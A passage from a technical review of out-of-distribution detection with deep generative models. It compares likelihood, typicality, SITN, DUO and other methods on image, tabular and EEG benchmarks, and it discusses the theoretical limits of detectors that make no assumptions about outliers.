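| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.298 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.866 | 0.961 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.455 | 0.678 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.331 | 0.677 | 0.755 | 0.457 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.349 | 0.883 | 0.659 | 0.246 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
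| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.712 | 0.545 | 0.703 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.748 | 0.528 | 0.647 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.911 | 0.984 |

Likelihood regret does better than likelihood on all five pairs in the top half of the table but worse on four of the five reversed pairs. Resultant never does worse than likelihood in this table. It raises the AUROC on images of a single colour from almost zero to 0.801, but reaches only 0.530 on traffic signs.

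Li and colleagues derive that their corrections can't shrink the average gap, but they assume that in-distribution images have the higher average complexity score. This isn't guaranteed for every outlier source. If all the outliers needed exactly 20 patterns, they would all score 1, while the training images, which vary in how many patterns they need, would average less than 1. The correction would then favour the outliers. Typicality has the same weakness when outliers are less varied than the training data.

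### Signal in the Noise

Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, runs a flow matching model backwards to turn an image into a latent vector, then tests whether that vector looks like Gaussian noise. It doesn't use the likelihood. If the model is perfect, the latent vectors of in-distribution images follow a standard Gaussian, and those of images from any other source follow a different distribution.

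Detecting this difference between distributions would normally take many images. SITN can test a single image because the coordinates of a standard Gaussian vector are independent and follow the same bell curve. The latent vector of a 32 × 32 colour image thus acts as 3,072 separate draws from that curve, which is enough for a statistical test.

The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the coordinates have the right distribution. It sorts them from smallest, Z₍₁₎, to largest, Z₍D₎, and compares them with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

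S_AD = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(Z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(Z₍D+1−i₎))]

The sum runs over i from 1 to D, the number of coordinates. S_AD is large when the distribution of the coordinates has the wrong average, spread or shape. Because S_AD sorts the coordinates, it can't detect a pattern in their positions.

SITN tests for patterns in the latent vector by using a Fourier transform to compute the power at each frequency. The statistic S_CV is the standard deviation of these powers divided by their mean. For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so S_CV is about 1. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and raises S_CV. For example, a checkerboard pattern that puts 2% of the total power into one of 3,072 frequencies raises S_CV to about 1.47, whereas chance changes it by only a few hundredths. Doubling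 every coordinate leaves S_CV unchanged, so only S_AD would detect such an error of scale.

The two statistics have different scales, so SITN converts each to a rank from 0 to 1 by comparing it with in-distribution calibration images. The final score is the higher rank, so an image scores high if either statistic is unusually high. For example, if a test image has a higher S_AD than 60% of the calibration images and a higher S_CV than 99% of them, its score is 0.99.

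Taking the higher of two ranks increases the number of false alarms. If the statistics were independent, about 9.8% of in-distribution images would score above 0.95, instead of the intended 5%. To correct for this, SITN uses half of the calibration images to compute the ranks and the other half to find the threshold that gives the chosen false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured rate closely followed the target.

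Bomatter and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in this rate. With n calibration images, the true rate exceeds the target by at most

4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. They reserved 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation. If all of these serve for calibration and δ is 0.05, the limit is about 14.6 percentage points, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the rate is below about 20%. The bound is probably much looser than necessary. Once the first half of the images has fixed the score, sampling error in the threshold comes only from the second half. Apart from ties, the second term alone should then be enough, which is about 2.7 points.

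The following AUROCs all come from the same flow matching models:

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
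| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| Mean | | 0.581 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.916 |

SITN does better than likelihood on five dataset pairs and almost matches it on the sixth. It is still weak on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where an AUROC of 0.671 means that it ranks a random CIFAR-10 image and a random CelebA image in the wrong order about a third of the time.

SITN averaged 0.85 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.59 for likelihood. It detected JPEG compression (0.97) and snow (0.96) especially well, but did poorly on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). It scored 0.91 on added Gaussian noise, where likelihood had a perfect score, so SITN also sometimes fails Li and colleagues' test.

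These results depend partly on how the method combines the statistics. When Bomatter and colleagues replaced the higher rank with DoSE's sum of log-densities, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.946 to 0.915. Computing the ranks from training images instead of held-out ones barely changed the AUROC, but held-out images are safer for setting the false-alarm rate.

SITN fails most obviously on images with large plain backgrounds. The network doesn't turn these areas fully into noise, so their outlines remain visible in the latent vector and raise S_AD. This happens with both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, some of which get very high scores. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's U-Net architecture, which processes an image at several resolutions, causes this.

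Calibration controls the false-alarm rate only on average across in-distribution images, so it doesn't solve this problem. A detector that rejects 5% of these images overall could still reject a much larger share of those that show, for example, an aeroplane against a clear sky. A less accurate flow should also miss more outliers, even though calibration keeps the average false-alarm rate the same.

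SITN adds little computation beyond running the flow backwards. It doesn't need the divergence integral that a likelihood calculation requires, and sorting the coordinates and computing their frequencies take negligible time.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. Mark Graham and colleagues used one for OOD detection in 2022 by adding noise to a test image, reconstructing it and measuring the error. A model trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles should reconstruct new photographs of that kind better than other images.

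Reconstruction error can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, split the average gap in error between the two sources into two parts:

E_Q[error] − E_P[error] = (difficulty of Q − difficulty of P) + mismatch

The difficulty of a source is the error that the best denoiser for that source would make. The mismatch is the average squared difference between the predictions of the best denoisers for P and Q on noisy OOD images. The mismatch can't be negative, but the whole gap can be negative if Q is much easier to denoise than P. The decomposition resembles the earlier one for likelihood, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy.

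To estimate these terms on real images, Javid and colleagues also used a denoiser trained on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers were much easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, so the house numbers looked more normal by simple reconstruction error. This failure depends on the procedure, since in the same paper's comparison the more elaborate method of Graham and colleagues scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using 350 network evaluations per image.

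The DUO detector combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input. Sensitivity can help when reconstruction error is misleading. Suppose the training data consist of the numbers −1 and +1 in equal shares, every outlier is 0, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. Given a noisy value x, the best denoiser predicts tanh(x), which is close to 0 when x could have come from either number. The average squared error is about 0.45 for the training data and 0.39 for the outliers, so reconstruction error wrongly ranks the outliers as more normal. But the prediction changes fastest near 0, so its average slope is higher for the outliers (about 0.61) than for the training data (about 0.45), and sensitivity ranks them correctly.

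DUO measures sensitivity in an intermediate layer, because later layers may weaken the signal. It adds noise to the image, shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how the layer's outputs change. The sensitivity score is the combined strength of the three largest patterns of change. DUO uses in-distribution images to put this score and the reconstruction error on a common scale, then takes their weighted average.

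On the main benchmark of 12 pairs, DUO uses no pretrained features and no outside data. Javid and colleagues train each denoiser on the in-distribution dataset and calibrate the detector on 500 held-out images from it. They choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates these images from rotated and flipped copies, and use the same copies to set the weights. This calibration wouldn't work well for microscope slides or aerial photographs, where a rotated copy is as normal as the original.

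| Method | Mean AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | Network evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (Graham) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.496 | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.885 | 0.887 | 10 | 0.29 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.427 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.544 | 197 | 0.28 |

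EigenScore uses the uncertainty of the denoiser's final output. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA is 0.873, compared with 0.872 for DUO. This difference is too small to show that EigenScore is better, because an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.01 with 500 test images from each source.

DUO's remaining weakness is the choice of its settings. Javid and colleagues also tried choosing the layer and noise levels with validation outliers, which raised the average from 0.897 to 0.920. For the CIFAR and SVHN models, these outliers were CelebA faces. The entire net gain came from pairs whose test outliers were also CelebA faces. For example, CIFAR-100 against CelebA rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The average over the other nine pairs fell very slightly. Validation outliers evidently helped when they came from the same dataset as the test outliers, but these results show no wider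 benefit.

DiffPath scores an image by how fast the path between it and noise changes and how sharply that path bends. It relies on a diffusion model mapping even unfamiliar images to roughly ordinary noise, whereas SITN relies on the flow failing to do so. One DiffPath model can serve several training sets, and a single model trained on CelebA produced every DiffPath result in the comparison above. For the CIFAR detectors, CelebA is outside data, and in the two columns with CelebA outliers, the model had been trained on the same dataset it was supposed to flag. DiffPath's high scores there don't show what it can do with in-distribution data alone.

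### An entropy-based method with pretrained features

Kim and Yoon's method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), also leaves the density model unchanged and doesn't train on outliers. But it relies on ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so it uses more than in-distribution data.

SPEM compares a test image's ResNet features with those of every training image and takes the highest cosine similarity, λ. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image and uses the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score. A similarity of 0.95 gives a standard deviation of 0.02, while a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.16. Since noise sharply lowers likelihood, unfamiliar images should get lower scores.

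With ResFlow, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. But the similarity λ alone, without a flow, scored 0.995 and matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. A version that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, scored 0.994. In that version, the flow measures only the strength of the noise, which λ determines. Nearly all of the detection therefore comes from the pretrained features.

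Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can help when similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced λ with random values that separated in-distribution images from outliers only moderately well. With SVHN as training data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, SPEM scored 0.816 and the simulated λ scored 0.759. However, the likelihood of the original images scored 0.997 on the same pair, so adding noise according to a weak similarity signal destroyed most of the information the flow already provided.

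### What the matched comparisons show

Bomatter and colleagues made the closest comparison with an ensemble, using the same kind of flow matching model, datasets and image sizes for both methods. SITN averaged 0.916 over six dataset pairs with one model, while the WAIC score averaged 0.553 with five.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the WAIC ensemble score did better in the VAE experiments of Li and colleagues than in the failed replications with other kinds of model. It reached 0.943, almost equal to Resultant's 0.945. Averaged over all ten dataset pairs, however, WAIC scored 0.733, above the background-model ratio (0.717) but below likelihood regret (0.757) and Resultant (0.879).

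In Kim and Yoon's experiments with ResFlow, single-input typicality averaged 0.841 over ten pairs, while the ratio to a background model trained on corrupted training images averaged 0.694. With Glow, the averages were 0.741 and 0.590. Kim and Yoon corrupted 20% of the pixels in every case, so the ratio might have done better if they had tuned it on validation outliers, as Ren and colleagues did.

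Javid and colleagues' results with Glow average 0.701 for typicality, 0.693 for DoSE and 0.698 for WAIC over 12 pairs, so WAIC's ensemble gives it no advantage there. These results can't be compared fairly with DUO's 0.897, because DUO uses a different score and a diffusion model instead of Glow. DUO beats or equals SITN on all six pairs that both papers test, but with a different model and only 500 test images from each source.

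There is no fair comparison between these detectors and those trained with auxiliary outliers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SITN's AUROC of 0.946 is well above the 0.758 that Hendrycks and colleagues got from outlier exposure, but they used PixelCNN++ in 2018. Schirrmeister and colleagues reached 0.986, the same as DUO, using Glow with a general background model and an outlier loss. A direct test would fine-tune one flow matching or diffusion model on auxiliary outliers and compare it with SITN or DUO applied to an unmodified copy.

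Such a test would be most useful on datasets that look alike, where single-model detectors still have the most room to improve. DUO scored only 0.657 when trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with outlier exposure that did better on that pair, but the auxiliary outliers barely helped it, so its advantage over DUO probably comes mostly from class labels.

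## Whether any detector can work without assumptions about outliers

The mathematics supports the claim that every detector relies on some assumption about outliers. Most of the remedies need something beyond one model and its training data, such as a second model or a set of example outliers. Their defenders can argue that this requirement, which looks like a disadvantage, only makes the assumption explicit. But a more detailed assumption isn't necessarily better, since it is also easier to get wrong.

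### The best possible test

Suppose a designer knew the density q of the outliers as well as the density p of the in-distribution data. Flagging a small region around x catches outliers in proportion to q(x) and raises false alarms in proportion to p(x). If the false-alarm rate can be at most, say, 5%, the designer should start with the regions where q(x)/p(x) is highest and continue until the rate reaches 5%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more outliers.

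The lemma holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). Bayes' rule leads to the same ratio, since the odds that x is an outlier equal q(x)/p(x) times the odds before observing x. A density model supplies only p(x), which in general doesn't determine the ratio.

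### What likelihood assumes

A likelihood detector flags x when p(x) is low, or equivalently when 1/p(x) is high. This is the Neyman–Pearson test when the outlier density q is constant. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) concludes that most work on the subject implicitly assumes that outliers are uniform over the region where in-distribution data occur. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) had already interpreted the method this way, as *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out.

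For images, uniform outliers look like television static, which likelihood detects very well. House numbers look nothing like it.

Likelihood is the best possible score whenever q(x)/p(x) rises as p(x) falls, which is true of uniform outliers and some others. In the earlier Gaussian example, no score beats likelihood when the outliers have twice the standard deviation of P, but likelihood gives the worst possible ranking when they have 0.9 times that standard deviation. A fairer version of the assumption is that outliers spread more widely than the training data, which is false when the training data is CIFAR-10 and the outliers are SVHN.

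Every other anomaly score is also optimal for some kind of outlier. Let S(x) be any such score, and suppose the outliers have density q(x) proportional to p(x) · h(S(x)), where h is a positive, bounded, increasing function. Then q(x)/p(x) is proportional to h(S(x)), so ranking by S is the best possible test for these outliers. Choosing a score therefore implies an assumption about outliers, even if the designer doesn't intend one.

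Typicality tests also need assumptions about outliers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the sequence of 100 heads is atypical, although it is about 850 billion times more likely than any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so small size and high probability are not enough reason to prefer the original set.

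*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a similar problem for Gaussian vectors, where whether a vector counts as an outlier depends on which property the detector checks. A detector that checks length would flag the zero vector but accept a vector of 3,072 ones. One that checks the average of the coordinates would do the opposite, because the zero vector's average is exactly as expected and the other vector's is about 55 standard deviations too high.

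### The choice of coordinates

The assumption of uniform outliers also depends on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides of up to 1 metre, and that side length x has density 1.5√x. Larger tiles are then more common. Another inspector records each tile's area, a = x². For an invertible change of variable z = f(x), the densities obey

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

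Here f′(x) = 2x, so the density of the area is 1.5√x / 2x = 0.75/√x, which falls as tiles get larger.

| Tile side | Density of side length | Density of area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.81 m | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Both inspectors have perfect density models of the same tiles, but the first inspector's detector treats the small tile as more anomalous and the second's treats the large one as more anomalous. If a third inspector records x^1.5, the density is 1 everywhere, and neither likelihood nor typicality can distinguish the tiles.

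The inspectors disagree because outliers that are uniform in side length are not uniform in area. The ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same because changing from side length to area divides both densities by 2x, which cancels.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can reassign the densities of almost any continuous data. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes the density at every point equal to that score. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping data to a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, therefore doesn't determine which points are anomalous.

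Their most concrete example is a picture of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density detector flags only the grey ones. This is because the black pixels spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so black and white have the same density.

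Not everyone accepts that a detector should give the same answer in all coordinates. According to appliedAI TransferLab's *perfect density models*, a short review of the paper, ICLR referees rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. There is a good reason to record a picture by pixel brightness, since small changes in brightness usually look small to people. But choosing coordinates for this reason relies on prior knowledge about what counts as unusual.

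The argument also applies less directly to discrete data. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to images with 256 brightness levels, and relabelling the levels doesn't change those probabilities. The model still assigns higher probabilities to house numbers than to photographs, so the choice of coordinates can't fully explain the likelihood failure.

### No detector beats chance on every source

Zhang and colleagues prove that every detector of the usual kind has outliers it can't detect at all. Their result has three conditions:

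- The detector judges one input at a time.
- It uses a fixed score φ(x), which may depend on perfect knowledge of P but not on the outliers.
- The score doesn't fully identify the input. For some range of scores that occurs with positive probability, several different inputs must share each score.

Under these conditions, there are sources Q, different from P, for which the share of outliers caught equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

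The proof constructs such a source. The source draws a score with the same probabilities as under P, then chooses among the inputs that have this score, favouring some of them more than P does. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not of the scores, so no threshold on the score can separate the source from P. For example, suppose P gives four images the probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and each image's score is its probability under P. A source with probabilities 0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 produces a score of 0.3 as often as P does.

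A detector can do even worse. Suppose the outliers are the half of P's inputs that the detector scores as most normal. An outlier then scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input only a quarter of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25. This construction doesn't need the third condition.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites later, related theorems showing that out-of-distribution detection is not, in general, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable without assumptions about the distributions involved. A task is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best achievable performance.

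These results have little bearing on the outliers that matter in practice. The proof of Zhang and colleagues needs only outliers drawn from inputs that P can produce, but in different proportions. For example, a source could send ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with fewer trucks, and few operators would want a detector to flag one of those photographs. The proof also shows only that for each detector some source defeats it, which is much weaker than showing that a single realistic source defeats every detector.

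The result also allows perfect detection when P could never produce any of the outliers. The true density p is then zero on all of them, so likelihood from a perfect model has an AUROC of 1 in any coordinates. Zhang and colleagues think house numbers and CIFAR-10 meet this condition, so they attribute the failure to estimation error, though they accept that nobody can test whether the condition holds.

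Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the two overlap. But this overlap would hardly matter. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and every pixel value in a house number differs by 0.1 from the corresponding value in the nearest possible photograph. The exact log-density of the house number would still be well over 100,000 nats lower than that of a typical noisy photograph.

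### When a worse model detects better

If the sources do overlap substantially, a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example. In-distribution data X follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers Y follow N(2, 1). The density model is N(m, 1), so it ranks inputs by distance from m. The true model has m = 0.

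The AUROC is the probability that Y lies farther from m than X does. This happens when (Y − m)² − (X − m)² is positive, and the expression factors into

(Y − X)(Y + X − 2m) > 0

The two factors are independent Gaussians with variance 2 and means 2 and 2 − 2m. Their product is positive when both are positive or both are negative, so

AUROC = Φ(√2) · Φ(√2(1 − m)) + Φ(−√2) · Φ(−√2(1 − m))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since Φ(√2) is about 0.921, the true model scores 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.855. As m goes to minus infinity, the second factor is almost certain to be positive and the AUROC rises to 0.921. The lemma confirms that no score can do better, because q(x)/p(x) = e^(2x − 2) increases with x, and measuring distance from a point far to the left also ranks inputs by x.

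The table also covers outliers on the other side, at N(−2, 1). The second column gives the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, in nats.

| m | KL divergence | AUROC, outliers at 2 | AUROC, outliers at −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | ∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.710 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 | 0.710 |

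The models with m = −1 and m = 1 fit the in-distribution data equally well, yet one detects outliers at 2 almost as well as any detector could, while the other does no better than guessing.

The last two columns are good evidence for using the true density model, although the paper takes the example as evidence against density models. Moving m to the left helps only if the designer knows which side the outliers are on. If they are equally likely to be on either side, q(x)/p(x) rises with distance from zero in both directions, and the true model gives the best possible score. Moving m raises AUROC by 0.066 if the designer is right about the side but lowers it by 0.776 if not.

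Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. They treated a pretrained Glow model as the true source of images and trained a smaller Glow model on 40,000 samples from it, stopping early. The smaller model fitted held-out samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the pretrained model. But it detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

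Even when the sources don't overlap, a model can fit the in-distribution data almost perfectly and still fail to detect outliers. In another of their examples, P is uniform over a million inputs and the outliers are 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability onto the outliers loses only 0.01 nats of average log-likelihood. But it gives each outlier a slightly higher probability than any in-distribution input, so its AUROC is 0, compared with 1 for the true model.

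Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST with an added penalty on the likelihood of MNIST digits. The penalty lowered the average log-likelihood of clothing images only from −1,550 to −1,562, but raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.097 to 1.000. Two networks with almost the same fit can therefore rank outliers in opposite orders. The second AUROC is not a fair measure of a detector, however, because the model had trained on the kind of outlier it had to detect.

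### What in-distribution data can guarantee

None of these results stops an operator from controlling false alarms without any outliers. Take n in-distribution inputs that played no part in training, and compute for each new input

(1 + number of the n inputs that score as at least as anomalous) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the new input if this value is 5% or less. With 99 held-out inputs, this happens when at most four of them look at least as anomalous as the new one. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of held-out inputs. This limit holds for any score and any model, however inaccurate.

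The guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers a detector misses. A detector that assigns random scores meets the same guarantee and catches about 5% of outliers. To catch more, its score has to depend on a property that differs between outliers and normal data, and choosing that property requires an assumption about outliers.

A loose assumption about outliers may be enough. The SITN method of Bomatter and colleagues assumes that outliers give latent vectors whose coordinates have the wrong distribution or a repeating pattern. Like every score, SITN can't distinguish some sources from P. With a perfect flow, for example, reversing the sign of a latent vector changes neither of SITN's two statistics, so SITN can't distinguish P from a source that sends only images whose latent vector has a positive first coordinate. This failure is harmless because all of those images are ordinary in-distribution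 images.

A more specific assumption can fail when the real outliers don't fit it. Choi, Yoon and colleagues found that methods that make their training outliers by perturbing in-distribution data fail on certain datasets. SITN makes a looser assumption, but all of its tests used 32 × 32 images, so it is not yet known how well the assumption holds for sound, text or laboratory measurements.

### Assumptions and resources

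The defenders' reply conflates assumptions with resources. An assumption is a claim about outliers that the designer builds into the score, while a resource is something the user has to supply, such as data, computation or another model.

| Method | Assumption about outliers | What it needs besides one model and in-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | They spread more widely than the training data | Nothing |
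| Typicality | Their likelihoods are unusually high or low | Nothing |
| SITN | Their latent vectors don't look like Gaussian noise | Nothing |
| WAIC ensemble | Separately trained models disagree about them | Several more models |
| Outlier exposure | They resemble the auxiliary outliers in some useful way | Auxiliary outliers |
| Background-model ratio | The background model describes them better than the first model does | A second model, and often outliers for tuning or a broad dataset |
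| PNG correction | The model saves few bits on them compared with PNG | A suitable compressor |

Every method has an entry in the second column, but three need nothing extra. A designer can make an assumption explicit by writing it down, so wanting explicit assumptions is no reason to require an extra resource. Even a likelihood ratio doesn't need a second model. Choi, Yoon and colleagues propose one that uses a single trained model, with no outliers and no further training.

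Kim and Yoon describe SPEM as training-free, which is true of the steps they add, but the method depends on a classifier that others had already trained on ImageNet.

A resource is most valuable when it replaces an assumption. Blanchard and colleagues use a second, unlabelled sample that contains an unknown share π of outliers, such as the recent inputs to a system already in use. The density of this sample is (1 − π)p + πq, and dividing by p gives

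(1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x)

This rises whenever q(x)/p(x) rises, so both rank inputs in the same order. A classifier that learns to tell the clean sample from the mixed one therefore approximates the best possible test, whatever q is, and the designer doesn't need to know π. The method can find outliers even in regions where p is high, because the mixed sample will contain more inputs there than p alone would produce. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which covers only scores fixed without any information about the outliers.

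The mixed sample must contain outliers, and later outliers must come from the same source. The sample must also be large if outliers are rare. For classifiers of limited complexity, Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound on the excess share of missed outliers. The bound is proportional to 1/π, where π is the share of outliers in the mixed sample, and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample sizes. If outliers make up 1% of the mixed sample instead of 10%, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as much data.

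## What the requirements mean in practice

Whether an operator can meet a detector's extra requirements depends on the data and computing power available to them. A bank has records of past fraud, and a fruit grower can download photographs of things that aren't apple leaves, but a physicist looking for an unknown particle has no examples of one. Studies of fraud, brain recordings, plant disease and robots suggest that computing power and some outliers are often easy to get, but outliers that resemble the ones the detector will encounter are much harder to find.

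### Card fraud and other tabular data

Choi and colleagues tested their ensemble on card payments as well as images. According to *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), the public dataset they used covers 284,807 payments by European cardholders over two days in September 2013. Only 492 of these, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. Each payment has 30 features, 28 of them anonymised. Choi and colleagues trained small VAEs on normal payments alone and compared them with a classifier that also trained on known fraud:

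| Method | Training data | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VAE | Normal payments | 0.946 | 15.7% |
| Ensemble of VAEs | Normal payments | 0.947 | 15.2% |
| Classifier | Normal and fraudulent payments | 0.991 | 4.0% |

The ensemble takes little compute here, because the networks in each VAE have a single hidden layer of about 30 units, but it adds almost nothing. The classifier's lead matters more than it appears to from the AUROCs. At the dataset's fraud rate, catching 95% of fraud would produce about 24 false alarms per caught fraud with the classifier and 92 with the ensemble.

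That lead depends on future fraud resembling past fraud. In this experiment it does, since all the frauds date from the same two days. But fraudsters can change their methods, and the classifier has no training examples of schemes invented later. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025), which looks for new types of fraud in financial data, excludes classifiers for this reason. A density model can catch a new scheme if the payments look unusual, but it will miss fraud that imitates ordinary spending.

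The comparison may overstate the classifier's performance even on familiar fraud. The test set is described as containing all 492 frauds in the dataset. If that is right, it includes frauds the classifier was trained on. A better experiment would train on earlier months and test on later ones, but the dataset covers only two days.

The single VAE's good result fits a wider pattern. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (February 2026), Kim, Phee and Yoon trained a simple flow called NICE on normal examples from 47 tabular datasets. Plain likelihood had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods they tried, at 0.858 compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. It did worse than guessing on only one dataset, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5. Typicality did worse than plain likelihood overall.

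Kim and colleagues count a likelihood failure only if most other methods beat likelihood and the smallest of their leads exceeds a chosen margin. None of the 47 datasets met this definition, but it is very strict, since one method with a tiny lead rules out a failure. No method beat likelihood by more than 0.166 on any dataset, which is more convincing. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. An operator without labelled anomalies might do somewhat worse.

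They give two reasons for the difference from images. One is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If outliers have slightly lower entropy in every feature, their likelihood advantage adds up across features. In the earlier example of a Gaussian narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.9, likelihood ranks nearly all the outliers wrongly in 3,072 dimensions, but in ten dimensions its AUROC would be about 0.37. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compressed CIFAR-100 and SVHN images from 1,024 components to 30. The AUROC rose from 0.084 to 0.349, which is still worse than guessing, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

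The other reason is that the columns of a table are usually less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of directions in which each dataset really varies. This number is at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four standard image datasets, but between 39% and 81% of the number of features for four tabular datasets. Tables with very many or strongly related features, such as genomic data, are exceptions and may still need a remedy.

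### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (August 2026), Bomatter and Gouk used recordings of more than 2,300 people at Temple University Hospital. They trained a flow matching model on unlabelled two-second segments and a separate classifier to tell normal EEGs from abnormal ones. They used no outliers for training or tuning.

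To make test outliers, they altered ordinary recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic. They used the wrong sampling rate, shuffled some channels, measured voltages against a different reference electrode, or filtered out extra low or high frequencies. Each alteration had three settings, and the table gives the average AUROC over them:

| Alteration | Classifier confidence | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
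|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.972 |
| Shuffled channels | 0.543 | 0.741 | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| Different reference | 0.619 | 0.939 | 0.917 | 0.974 | 0.997 |
| Low frequencies removed | 0.497 | 0.429 | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.742 |
| High frequencies removed | 0.503 | 0.241 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.933 |
| Mean | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.903 |

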